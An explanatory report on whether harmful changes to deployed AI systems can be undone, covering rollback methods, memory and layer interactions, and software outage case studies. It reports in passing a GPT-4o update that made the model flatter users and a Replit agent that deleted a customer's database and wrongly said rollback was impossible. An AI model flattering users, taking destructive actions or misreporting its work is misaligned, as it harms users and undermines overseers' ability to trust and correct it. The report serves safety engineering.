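# Testing whether a harmful change in an AI model's behaviour can be undone

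## What it means to undo a change in a deployed AI system

A deployed AI system is an AI model in use by customers or the public, together with the software around it. Companies often change these systems by retraining the model, rewording its instructions (the prompt), adjusting its settings, or loosening or tightening its filters. Some of these changes make the system behave badly in ways that no test caught, and companies usually promise that they can undo them. The standard method is a rollback, which means putting an earlier version of the model, prompt, setting or filter back into service. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update had made its GPT-4o model flatter ChatGPT's users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), fuel their anger and urge them to impulsive actions.

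A company that trusts its rollback can test a little less before release, because it expects any mistake to be short-lived. So it matters whether the rollback would work. That depends first on what has changed, which is often something other than the model.

### One request, layer by layer

When someone asks a chatbot app how much of a painkiller is safe to take with a glass of wine, the software around the model, called the harness, puts the question into a much longer text before sending it to the model. The text begins with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation. (The operator is the company that runs the product, which may not be the company that trained the model.) The harness then adds the earlier turns of the conversation and notes from user memory, such as a note that the person has a liver condition. It may search the web or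 a database and add the documents it retrieves. It also sets which tools the model can use and its reasoning effort, which is how long the model works on a question before answering.

A filter, which is a separate rule or classifier, then screens the text for forbidden content, and a router picks one of many servers to handle it. Only after these steps does the system use the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, to turn the text into an answer. A second filter may check the answer before the system returns it, and the harness may save a note to memory for next time.

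The order varies between products, but *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which the model is the central component but not the only one, and the same model can support very different systems depending on what is built around it. A dangerous answer about the painkiller could appear because the model was retrained, because somebody cut a warning from the system prompt, or because the search retrieved a bad forum post, and the user would see no difference. The layers differ in who can change them and how fast. The speeds below are rough orders of magnitude.

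| Layer | Who can change it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer of the model | Weeks or months to train a new version; hours to a day or so to switch traffic to a saved one |
| System prompt | The operator | Minutes to hours |
| Harness settings | The operator | Minutes for a remote setting; days where users must install an update |
| Routing | Whoever runs the servers, often through automatic rules | Seconds to minutes |
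| Filters | The developer, the operator or both | Hours for a simple rule; longer for a classifier |
| Retrieved documents | Whoever edits the source, including strangers on the web | As soon as the search picks up the edit |
| User memory | The user, and the system itself during a conversation | At once, one note at a time |

System prompts can change substantially between releases. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) examined the prompts that the AI company Anthropic publishes for its Claude apps. They counted 12 dated releases for the Sonnet line of models, with an average of 1,319 words added or removed between releases, in prompts that recently ran to about 3,000 words. Some of these changes came with new models, but a prompt can also change while the model keeps its name. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to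 reproduce song lyrics*, gives the example of Haiku 4.5, whose October 2025 prompt was replaced in January 2026. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, such updates do not apply to the API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to the model. Two people using a Claude model with the same name may therefore be using different systems.

A model can behave very differently in its app than through its API. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) tested Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, on a prompt about ethnonationalist pseudo-science, where a higher score meant more validation. In October 2025, the web version's scores ranged from 10 to 92. Two weeks later, they were all between 70 and 75, though xAI had announced no new version. The API's average score stayed at 24.8 throughout. The only public clue to the cause was a post, reshared by Musk, about an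 update to Grok's system prompts.

Some filters can be changed faster than others. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a commercial filtering system whose makers can release simple signatures quickly. Its learned detectors need more checking because an update can change what they block in unexpected ways. A routing fault can degrade answers even when the weights have not changed. InfoQ (2025) reports Anthropic's finding that a routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour of 31 August 2025.

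Operators who build on someone else's model see little of what changes in it. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) point out in *Test Before You Deploy* that providers alter weights, safety policies and servers while the model's address stays the same. In their small trial, database code written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next. They suspect an unannounced infrastructure change, but ordinary randomness could also explain the failure, and an operator would have no sure way to tell which it was.

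Sometimes the AI system makes the change itself. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) deals with agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. These agents rewrite their own prompts, memories and tool settings as they work, so the list of things to restore grows without anyone deciding that it should.

### Rollback, fix forward and kill switch

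A rollback usually restores the last known good version, which is the most recent one that was in service and behaved acceptably. The main alternative is to fix forward, which means correcting the fault with a new change instead of restoring an old version. A kill switch is a cruder option that quickly turns off a component without replacing it. For example, if the painkiller answer came from a bad web page, the operator could switch off web search and let the chatbot answer without it.

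Engineers disagree about whether to roll back or fix forward. Hilton (2017), in *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, describes how Google rolls back first and investigates afterwards. He argues that people who write a fix in a hurry make mistakes, and that even a fix that works takes the service further from a properly tested state. Rolling back is also possible when the people who could write a fix are unavailable. The engineer josvisser recalls a release that started throwing errors while the developers who understood the faulty code were asleep, nine time zones away. He rolled the site back to the last known good version, which outraged colleagues who were used to fixing forward.

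mcfunley's *You can't have a rollback button* argues instead that a complete rollback should be a last resort, because a big release bundles many changes and nobody can reason through the effects of reversing them all at once. It recommends releasing gradually, keeping off switches for individual features, and reversing small pieces by rolling forward.

This advice suits software that comes in small pieces, but model weights don't come that way. OpenAI describes testing many adjustments to training separately and then combining them into a single updated model. After that, a developer can't remove one adjustment the way a programmer would remove a few lines of code. Fixing forward in the weights means more training. Under time pressure, the developer can only restore the whole previous checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), which also discards whatever the update improved, or patch a layer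 that is quicker to change, such as the system prompt.

In practice, companies use a mix of methods. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined serious incidents at Microsoft from 2020 to early 2024. Engineers resolved 15.2% of them by rolling back code (8.9%) or configuration (6.3%), and only 7.6% by writing new code. Improvised fixes were the most common, at 22.4%, and 19.7% of incidents cleared up by themselves.

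Calling an earlier version "last known good" is also a judgement, and it may mean only that nobody had complained about that version yet. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a plan for responding to dangerous behaviour in released models, allows for this. It suggests that a developer pulling a model from the market may also have to pull earlier versions if it cannot tell whether going back to them would solve the problem.

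### Three meanings of "undone"

Real Python's *rollback* defines a rollback as returning a running system to a known-good version, "undoing the change as if it had never shipped". That phrase conflates putting the old version back in service, restoring the old behaviour, and repairing the harm that the change did while it was live.

An engineer can check whether the old version is back by looking up which checkpoint each server is running and which prompt the harness is sending. These records can't show whether the old behaviour is back, because behaviour comes from all the layers together. Suppose the operator of the painkiller chatbot restores last month's checkpoint but keeps the system prompt it rewrote for the newer model. Every record of the model version is correct, but nobody has ever tested this combination. User memory can also carry effects over. OpenAI saw cases in which memory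 made flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Conversely, a well-chosen prompt patch can bring back the old behaviour while the new weights are still running. Only an evaluation, a repeatable test that scores behaviour on a fixed set of prompts, can show whether the old behaviour is back.

Undoing a change to a deployed system doesn't undo harm already done. Lonkar notes that rollback restores configuration but cannot reverse irreversible actions in the outside world. Restoring last week's prompt doesn't recall an email or a wire transfer that an agent has sent, or undo the harm to the person who took too many painkillers. Such harm can only be remedied, and O'Brien and colleagues include notifying and compensating customers in the recovery stage of their plan, alongside restoring the service. Some losses are easy to make good. After faults in its coding tool Claude Code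 in spring 2026, Anthropic reset every subscriber's usage limits, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, but it is harder to make up for the hours a programmer lost to bad suggestions.

### The ability to undo as a safety property

Chemical plants have automatic systems that shut a process down when pressure or temperature runs too high. Most of the time these systems do nothing, so a stuck valve in one can go unnoticed for years. The probability that the system will fail when needed therefore rises with time until a test reveals the fault and somebody repairs it, according to *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator. Tests can also miss faults, for instance because some parts cannot be tested while the plant is running.

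Like this equipment, a rollback sits idle until an emergency and can break in the meantime. It breaks because something around it changes, rather than because it wears out as a valve does. For example, a new release may expect a different data format, or somebody may reassign the spare servers that the old model would need. A successful test therefore probably loses value more with each release than with each month.

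The claim under study is therefore that the ability to undo a change is a safety property in its own right. Undoing a change requires a target, which is a particular version and its behaviour, and a path back to it, made up of saved files, permissions, hardware and people. There is also a time limit, after which too much harm has got through. The attempt can fail at any of these points. A written rollback procedure describes the path, but it doesn't show that the checkpoint still loads, that the one engineer with permission can be reached, or that the chatbot will return to its old answer about painkillers.

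### How much harm gets through

The time limit should be stated in numbers. Writing for Google, Taylor (*Shrinking the impact of production incidents using SRE principles*, 2019) and Sachto (*Are your SLOs realistic?*, 2022) break an incident into the time to detect it, the time to repair it and the share of users it affects. For an AI system, it helps to split the repair time into the time to decide to roll back and the time to carry out the rollback, because each has different obstacles.

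Detection runs from the first harmful answer until a responsible person knows of the problem. It is quick when the failure is obvious. On 14 December 2025, a network fault left requests to several Claude models unanswered. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2025) gives a timeline in which the whole incident, including the reversal, lasted 78 minutes. A wrong answer about painkillers that is fluent and polite doesn't trigger an error alert. Chen and colleagues found that at Microsoft, people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other services. The AI incidents also took longer to bring under control (1.12 against 0.65 in the company's undisclosed units of time). Nearly half of those AI services were still in development or preview, so monitoring has probably improved since.

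Decision is the period between learning of a problem and acting on it. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, and users complained soon afterwards. Anthropic says it tried on-screen notices and a clearer effort selector before it reversed the change on 7 April. The reversal was a change to a default setting, and Anthropic spent most of those five weeks finding out whether it was needed. O'Brien and colleagues want companies to decide in advance who may order a correction, and mention Toyota's practice of letting any worker on the line stop production.

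Execution is the time it takes to move users off the bad version. Automation shortens it, but as Sachto notes, even an automatic switch takes a while to have its effect. Put together:

**harmful answers = answers per hour × harmful share × (detection + decision + ½ × execution)**

The factor of one half assumes that the bad version's share of traffic falls at a constant rate from 100% to zero over the execution period, and so averages 50%.

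Suppose a hypothetical service gives 1,000,000 answers an hour and a bad update makes 0.1% of them harmful, or 1,000 an hour. The company needs 48 hours to detect the problem, 2 to decide what to do and 24 to roll back the update. Counting the rollback at half its length, that is 48 + 2 + 12 = 62 hours, or 62,000 harmful answers. Cutting the rollback from 24 hours to one would prevent 11,500 of them, while halving the detection time would prevent 24,000, so this company should work on detection first. If detection took only one hour, faster rollback would help more, because 12,000 of the 15,000 harmful answers would come during the rollback.

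Patching a layer that can be changed faster also helps. If a new system prompt halves the share of harmful answers as soon as the company decides to act, it prevents 6,000 harmful answers while the slower rollback proceeds.

The formula assumes that the bad version reaches everybody at once. A gradual rollout releases a change to a small share of traffic first, and at 5% of traffic the same delays let through 3,100 harmful answers. The fault can be harder to detect, however, because fewer harmful answers also mean fewer complaints. Hilton warns that a fault affecting a small fraction of requests may not show up in overall monitoring until most servers run the new release. But detection would have to take about 51 days instead of two before the gradual rollout let through as many harmful answers as the full one.

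It also assumes that the rollback works. Suppose the old version returns on schedule, but the share of harmful answers falls only by half because part of the cause lay in another layer. The system then continues to give 500 harmful answers an hour, and the team, believing the incident is over, has to detect the problem again. If that takes another 48 hours, the system will give 24,000 more harmful answers.

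## When a change can be reversed in principle

In ordinary software, a rollback often fails because the old version can't read what the new one has written. *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, an article from Amazon Web Services, gives the most common reason that a rollback is impossible as a change of protocol (the formats and timings on which programs agree). For example, an update might start compressing files before saving them. If engineers find an unrelated fault a day later and restore the old version, it can't use anything saved that day because it has no code for decompressing files.

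A version can therefore be restored safely only if it can read everything the newer version wrote. With two versions there are four cases:

| | Data from the old version | Data from the new version |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version reads** | Normal running before the update | Needed for a rollback |
| **New version reads** | Needed for the update | Normal running after the update |

Developers see the bottom row whenever they test an update. They may never see the top right cell until they roll back, unless the update reaches servers a few at a time and the two versions run side by side. "Data" here includes messages as well as files. AWS describes two servers that signal to each other every five seconds and disconnect if a signal is late. Even if an update only lengthens the interval to ten seconds, the old servers start disconnecting from the new ones.

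*Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) examines 123 upgrade failures in eight widely used systems. In 63% of them, two versions handled the same data in incompatible ways, and 60% of those conflicts involved stored data rather than messages. In about two-thirds of the conflicts, one version could not parse the other's data, and in the rest it parsed the data but misinterpreted them. For example, an older program using the messaging system Kafka left one field at its default value. The newer version interpreted this as meaning that no expiry time would be needed, and the system failed because one was. These were failed upgrades rather than failed rollbacks, so the proportions may not carry over, but cases in the top right cell can fail in the same two ways.

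### Releasing a change in two phases

The standard remedy is to make every server able to read the new format before any server writes it. In AWS's example, a service is moving its stored records from one format, XML, to another, JSON. Version 1 reads and writes XML. In the first phase, every server receives version 2, which reads both formats but still writes XML. Going back to version 1 is safe because no JSON exists yet. In the second phase, version 3 starts writing JSON. If it causes problems, the engineers can return to version 2, which can read the JSON records version 3 wrote.

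This makes it safe to roll back one version but not two, because version 1 still can't read JSON. AWS therefore waits between the phases, usually for a few days, until a return to version 1 seems unlikely. It also checks that every server has received the first-phase update, since many deployment tools report success once a minimum number of machines are healthy.

Google offers a two-step upgrade of this kind to customers who use Kubernetes, open-source software that manages programs across many machines. Fan and Zhou explain in *Introducing two-step control plane minor upgrades with rollback safety* that the customer first installs the new program while it keeps behaving like the old one, for between six hours and seven days. The new features then turn on, automatically if the customer does nothing. After that, according to Google Cloud, the customer can't roll back to the previous minor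 version, so a fault that takes eight days to notice is found too late to be undone this way.

To test for all this, AWS engineers install the new version on about half of a test fleet, then on the rest, and then roll the whole fleet back. They stay at each stage long enough for every background job to run at least once. The test fleet has to resemble the real one. AWS describes one test environment that had a single server per service and another that updated all its servers at once. The old and new versions never ran together in either environment, so the tests could not catch conflicts between them.

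Kubernetes' *KEP-4330* (2023), the proposal behind Google's product, includes a standard questionnaire with a stricter question: "Was the upgrade->downgrade->upgrade path tested?" The second upgrade matters because the old version writes data after the downgrade and may save a record without a field it doesn't recognise. The field is then missing when the new version reads the record. In the text for release 1.31, the answer was blank.

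Such tests can be small. Zhang and colleagues found that three machines were enough to trigger any of the failures they studied, and that nearly 90% of the failures required no special timing.

### Notes that outlast the model that wrote them

A language model accepts almost any text, so a restored model will rarely fail to parse what the later version wrote. The danger is that this text can change the restored model's behaviour without causing an error. Suppose an update makes a chatbot flatter its users, and the chatbot also writes notes to user memory. A man describes his plan to leave his job and open a restaurant. The faulty version encourages him, he is pleased, and it saves a note that he likes agreement and finds criticism discouraging. Three days later the company restores the previous checkpoint. The harness puts the note into his next conversation, as it does with every note, and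 the restored model keeps praising his plan. The server records show the right version everywhere, and an evaluation that runs without user memory would show the behaviour from before the update.

How likely this is depends on the software that writes the notes. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) gave models questions after simulated chats in which a user had voiced a mistaken belief. They counted how often a model repeated the user's error on a question it otherwise got right. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 did so in 1.6% of cases when it saw the full earlier chat, and in 40.2% when it saw only the notes that Mem0, a commercial memory system, had extracted from it.

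They also varied how the earlier assistant had behaved, which is close to the restaurant case. On moral questions, with a memory system called Zep, the rate was 24.8% if the earlier assistant had supported the user's mistake and 15.7% if it had pushed back. With Mem0, the rates were 43.7% and 42.1%. So a flattering version would leave worse notes than a critical one in Zep, but only slightly worse notes in Mem0, where the notes did harm in both cases.

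The effect of saved notes also depends on which model is restored. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, built memory profiles from two weeks of real conversations with 38 people. With these profiles, overly agreeable advice rose 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% in Claude Sonnet 4, but did not change significantly in GPT 5.1. None of these experiments rolled a model back, but they show that notes can carry flattery from one conversation to another, which the restaurant example depends on.

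Goyal and Ray's *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) comes closest to filling in the reader-writer table for AI memory. Two small open models, Llama and Qwen, compressed 48 invented histories into notes, and each then answered factual questions from its own notes and from the other's.

| | Notes by Llama | Notes by Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama reads** | 37.6% correct | 47.5% correct |
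| **Qwen reads** | 33.9% correct | 47.2% correct |

Qwen lost 13 points when it was given Llama's notes, while Llama gained 10 from Qwen's. A company that switched from Llama to Qwen would therefore see the loss immediately, but one that switched from Qwen to Llama would see it only after rolling back. A successful upgrade tells an operator little about whether rolling back will also go well. The questions tested recall rather than tone, and the models came from different families, so two successive versions of one model may well differ less. More encouragingly, *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) found that coding agents did better with another model's memories than with none, though they did best with their own.

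When Goyal and Ray replaced free-form notes with a fixed structure of subject, relation and value, changing the writer made almost no difference. That structure suits a deadline or an allergy, but it seems less suited to a remark about how somebody likes to be spoken to, which is the kind of note where flattery would go unnoticed.

An operator could adapt the two-phase release to memory by serving the new model version for some days while keeping its notes in a separate store that the old version never reads. The operator would merge the stores only when a rollback had become unlikely. AWS's advice to save a format version with every piece of data could be adapted too. If each note records which model version wrote it, the operator can later set aside the notes from a faulty one.

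Without such labels, the options for undoing a bad update are poor. Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026) observe in *ChronoMem* that agents usually add to or overwrite their memory with no way to undo the change. Their system saves a snapshot of the whole memory at every write. Restoring a snapshot from before the bad update would remove the note about the restaurant, but it would also remove a note, saved during the same three days, that another user has a liver condition. The painkiller chatbot described earlier needs that second note.

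Rewriting the notes afterwards doesn't work well either. Goyal and Ray set a target of 90% of the accuracy that a model reached with notes it had written itself. Repairs based on the old notes alone never reached it in 48 attempts, because the missing facts couldn't be recovered from those notes. With the original conversations, Qwen succeeded in 34 of 48 attempts, while Llama ran out of output space every time. Keeping the original conversations makes repair possible but reduces privacy.

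Some existing undo functions don't undo this much. The rewind function in Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) restores session state but not user-level information, so it would leave the restaurant note in place. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep memory and other state over long periods, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

### Combinations that have never run

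The painkiller chatbot with its old checkpoint and new prompt was one untested combination, and the number of possible combinations doubles with each layer that has an old and a new version. Five such layers, such as the weights, system prompt, harness settings, filters and document search index, can be combined in 2⁵ = 32 ways. If the company changed the layers one at a time, six of these combinations have run in service, the original system and the system after each change. If it changed them all at once, only two have.

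Suppose the company restores one of the five layers and leaves the other four changed. If it made the changes one at a time, only undoing the latest one returns the system to a combination that has run before. If it made all five in a single release, restoring any one layer produces a combination that has not run before.

Most untested combinations probably work. Zhang and colleagues found that testing consecutive versions was enough to expose more than 80% of upgrade failures, without trying every pair. But those were versions of the same program, and layers of an AI system can interact in less orderly ways. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each beneficial when tested alone, may have combined to make a GPT-4o update too flattering. The effect of removing one such change could be as hard to predict as the effect of adding it.

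A single layer can also be left partly changed. Document search often relies on embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar texts close together, and lists from different embedding models can't be meaningfully compared. Goyal and Ray upgraded an embedding model and found that accuracy rose by 11.9 points when they re-indexed everything but by only 5.0 when they re-indexed half. Both models produced lists of the same length, so the mixed index raised no error. A rollback that stopped halfway could leave the same mixture.

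The obvious precaution is to record the whole combination as one release and restore it together. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) lists prompts, tools, permissions and approval policies among the things an agent release can contain. Restoring everything returns the company to a combination that has already run, except for whatever users and agents have written since. As with a single checkpoint, it also removes the improvements. Changing one layer at a time avoids much of that loss. It also makes faults easier to trace, which is one reason the Kubernetes proposal gives for smaller upgrade steps.

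### Effects that no restored version can reach

Restoring an earlier version can't undo what an agent has done in the outside world, but a further action sometimes can. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into three kinds. An action is reversible if a second action exactly cancels it, as when an agent unticks a box on a form it has not submitted. It is compensable if no action exactly cancels it but a further action can bring about an acceptable result. It is irreversible if no such remedy exists or the cost is prohibitive.

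Compensation is an old idea in database engineering. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a design called the saga, which splits a long operation into short steps and pairs each step with another that undoes its effects. A hotel booking, for example, would be paired with a cancellation. Cancelling frees the room, but the guest may have lost a deposit and the hotel may have turned somebody else away.

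Sources differ on how to classify sending a message. *Task-State Governance* (2026) counts a mistaken notification as compensable because the agent can send a cancellation after it. *CoAgent* (2026) lists sending external mail among the operations that cannot be reversed at all. This stricter standard is the better default for safety. Vanlightly points out in *Remediation* that nobody can unread an email, and a correction to a bad medical email may reach the reader too late.

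Whether a change can be reversed can depend on preparation. An operator can restore a deleted file exactly from a backup, but if there is none, someone may be able to reconstruct only part of the file, which is compensation at best. *CoAgent* therefore has each tool save whatever it will need to reverse an action before taking it, such as a copy of a database it is about to delete. The system discards that copy once the agent's session is complete, so the option to undo the deletion also expires.

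Operators can't easily see which actions have such protection. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, lets toolmakers label their tools as read-only or destructive. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) notes that these labels don't directly show whether an inverse exists, who may carry it out, what compensation would cost or how long the action can still be undone. The agent's own account isn't reliable either. Vanlightly recounts how an agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's database and told the customer that a rollback was impossible, but the customer tried one anyway and recovered his data.

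Publishing a model's weights is the clearest case of a change that nobody can recall. A developer that serves a model from its own machines can stop serving it. If it has released the weights for download, it can take down the official copy, but other people's copies keep working and nothing obliges their owners to delete them, even after a better version comes out. All safety testing of open weights therefore has to come before release.

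### The case against a rollback button

Dan McKinley, the engineer mentioned earlier who prefers small forward corrections, thinks a rollback button is a bad idea even for ordinary websites. His main argument is that a running web application has no versions, only a current state that includes its databases, caches and users' browsers, and that the button replaces only the code.

McKinley demonstrates this with a few lines of code. The first version of a program fetches a number from a cache, a store of recently used values. The second version mistakenly puts the letter "x" in the cache and crashes when it tries to read that letter as a number. He restores the first version, but it crashes too, because the "x" is still in the cache. A third version repairs the program by detecting the bad value and fetching the right one from the database.

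He also argues that developers will take more foolish risks if they believe they can quickly reverse a mistake, and that people are more likely to press a button in a panic if it is within easy reach. He bases this on experience rather than measurements. Fan and Zhou, on the other hand, say that customers put off upgrades, including security patches, if they can't reverse them.

Correcting forward is difficult because it requires a diagnosis. McKinley's third version was easy to write because the error message displayed the bad value. When a model begins to flatter people, there is no such clue, and the cause may lie in the training data, the reward signals, the prompt or a mixture of these. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day, but it was still working out what had gone wrong several days after starting the rollback. Anthropic has needed weeks to trace some declines in quality.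 If either company had waited to understand the fault before acting, its users would have had to live with it until then.

McKinley's premise also fits some layers better than others. Answering questions doesn't change saved weights or a system prompt kept on file, so these are versions of the kind he says web applications don't have. Rolling back first is the better policy for them, provided that the restored combination has run before. His argument is right about user memory, document indexes and anything an agent has done in the world, because those keep changing while the faulty version is live, and somebody has to write a correction.

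He is also right that people should know what a rollback will reverse before they start one. AWS deployment guidance recommends that operators be able to compare the current release with the one they plan to restore, including changes to the source code. That works for a prompt, where anyone can read the deleted sentence. But comparing two checkpoints yields billions of slightly different numbers, from which an operator can learn very little about how the behaviour will change.

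In the restaurant case, the company would need both methods. It would restore the old checkpoint without waiting to find out what went wrong, and have the harness ignore every note written since the update. It could then take its time writing a program to sort those notes, keeping the ones about liver conditions and dropping the requests for agreement.

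## Software incidents in which the undo failed

Software companies and regulators have published detailed accounts of incidents in which engineers failed to undo a bad change or undid only part of it. The obstacle was different in each of five incidents between 2012 and 2026. None involved a language model, although one began with a data file for a machine-learning system.

### Knight Capital, 2012: a bad target

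Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router sent smaller orders to the stock exchanges until it had filled each customer's whole order. The router malfunctioned on 1 August 2012, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, investigated the failure.

According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), the router still contained a function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the part of Power Peg that counted completed trades and did not retest the function afterwards. From then on, Power Peg, if activated, would have kept sending orders after filling the customer's request.

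In July 2012 Knight wrote code for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange, intending it to replace Power Peg. The new code reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order. "Yes" now meant that the order belonged to the new programme, but on a server with the old code it still switched on Power Peg. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers and nobody checked the work.

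When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers processed the flagged orders correctly, while the eighth sent orders without limit. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

Its engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to stop the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which was a sensible thing to try. But flagged orders were still arriving, and without the new code those servers ran Power Peg too. If the servers shared the orders equally, the rollback raised the proportion of flagged orders reaching Power Peg from an eighth to 100%. The SEC doesn't say when the engineers did this or how much of the loss followed, but the loss averaged about $10 million a minute.

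The old code was safe only while no order carried the flag. It looked like a last known good version because it had run without trouble until the previous week. Knight restored the code without restoring the flag's old meaning, so the old version misread the flags set by the newer system.

Knight could have stopped the flagged orders, installed the new code on the eighth server, or disconnected the router. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Staff had also missed the error "Power Peg disabled" in 97 emails that an internal system sent them between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

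### CrowdStrike, 2024: machines out of reach

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers and watches for attacks. On 19 July 2024 it sent Windows machines a file of new detection rules that made them crash. CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Even so, 8.5 million systems crashed, according to *UpFuzz*, by Han, P C and colleagues (2026).

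CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch: the format for these rules allowed for 21 pieces of information about an event, but the program that applied the rules received only 20. Earlier rules accepted any value in the 21st place, so the program never read it. One of the new rules required a particular value there, which made the program read past the end of the 20-item list into other memory and crash Windows.

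Withdrawing the file protected machines that had been offline during those 78 minutes, but it did much less for those that had already crashed. The software saves its rule files to disk, and its driver, which runs inside the operating system, loads early in start-up to catch malware that also starts early. A restarted machine could therefore crash again before it had downloaded the correction. When that happened, somebody had to remove the file from each machine individually by other means.

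CrowdStrike's rollback took just over an hour for the machines it could reach, and days for many of the others. On 29 July, ten days after the crash, about 99% of the usual number of machines were online, which is close to normal because the number varies by about 1% from week to week. The formula for harmful answers given earlier assumes instead that the bad version's share of traffic falls steadily to zero during a rollback.

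CrowdStrike's customers could run its main software one or two versions behind the latest, which gave them some protection against a bad release. They could not do this with detection rules, which CrowdStrike classed as configuration data rather than code and did not release in stages. After the incident, it introduced staged releases for the rules, gave customers more control over the timing, and promised to test rollbacks of rule files as well as updates. An AI company could make a similar mistake by testing new weights for weeks but sending a new filter rule or system prompt to everyone at once.

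### Cloudflare, November 2025: a control panel that needed the broken network

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and blocks attacks and unwanted bots. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model needs a "feature file", a list of the traits it uses. Cloudflare generates a new file every few minutes and sends it across its whole network so the model can keep up with attackers.

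*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025), by the company's chief executive, describes how this file brought down much of the network. At 11:05 UTC engineers changed the permissions on a database, and the query that built the file began to return duplicate rows. The file grew past the limit of 200 features that the software on Cloudflare's servers could accept, and the software crashed. Customers' websites began to show errors at 11:28.

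The engineers were slow to find the cause, partly because Cloudflare was making the database change gradually. The query produced a bad file when it ran on a part of the database that already had the change, and a good file otherwise, so the network kept failing and recovering. This made the engineers suspect an attack. Their suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page, which was hosted elsewhere, happened to go down at the same time.

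By 13:37 the engineers were confident that the file was the cause, and they began restoring the last known good version. They first had to stop the automatic process that made the file, because it could have replaced the good version with another bad one within minutes. They then tested the old file, put it into the distribution queue by hand and forced the servers' software to restart. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, after 129 minutes of diagnosis and 53 minutes of rollback.

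Customers manage their settings through an online dashboard, whose login page uses Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots. Turnstile had failed along with the network, as had a storage service that the dashboard needed. From 11:30 to 13:10, most customers who weren't already logged in therefore couldn't get into the dashboard to switch off bot scoring. After the engineers restored the file, a backlog of login attempts overloaded the dashboard until about 15:30.

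A partial rollback at 13:05 had helped in the meantime. The engineers moved two services to an earlier version of the traffic-handling software, which had the same fault but did less damage. Customers on that version saw no errors, but it gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that used these scores to block bots would have turned real visitors away.

### Cloudflare, December 2025: an untested path

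After the November outage, Prince announced that Cloudflare would add more kill switches. Seventeen days later, an existing kill switch caused another outage.

On 5 December, Cloudflare engineers were increasing how much of each web request their security filter could inspect (Cloudflare, 2025). They wanted to protect customers from a newly disclosed weakness in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. During the gradual release, they noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time, so they turned it off with a kill switch that takes effect across the whole network within seconds. They had used the switch in several earlier incidents, and they followed its written procedure.

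The testing tool relied on a rule with the action "execute", which runs another set of rules. Nobody had ever used the kill switch on a rule of this type. The switch skipped the rule as intended, but a later step crashed because it needed a result from every "execute" rule and the skipped rule had none. This bug had been in the code for years. The newer version of the software, written in a programming language that prevents this kind of error, kept working.

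The customers who lost service accounted for about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare handles. The change went out at 08:47, and automatic alerts led the company to declare an incident three minutes later. Engineers took another 21 minutes to work out what to reverse, and reversed the change at 09:11. Service was back a minute later, 25 minutes after the change went out.

The previous uses of the switch were good evidence that it could turn off similar rules, but little evidence that it could turn off an "execute" rule, because the code that ran afterwards was different. Similarly, turning off the painkiller chatbot's web search might work on questions that need no search but fail on those where the harness needs a list of documents to pass to the model.

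### Cloudflare, February 2026: damage that survived the undo

By February 2026, Cloudflare was running a programme called Code Orange: Fail Small to release configuration changes gradually and make them easier to reverse. The programme also aimed to remove circular dependencies from emergency procedures, so that staff and customers could reach the controls during an incident (Tuber and Trumic, 2026, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*). A change made as part of the programme caused the next outage, on February 20.

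Some Cloudflare customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, and Cloudflare announces to the rest of the internet that it will accept traffic for those addresses. Staff used to remove unwanted blocks by hand. A new automatic task was supposed to request the blocks awaiting deletion from Cloudflare's address system, but its request left one value blank. The system treated this as a request for every block, and the task began to delete them all, along with the settings that connected them to Cloudflare's products.

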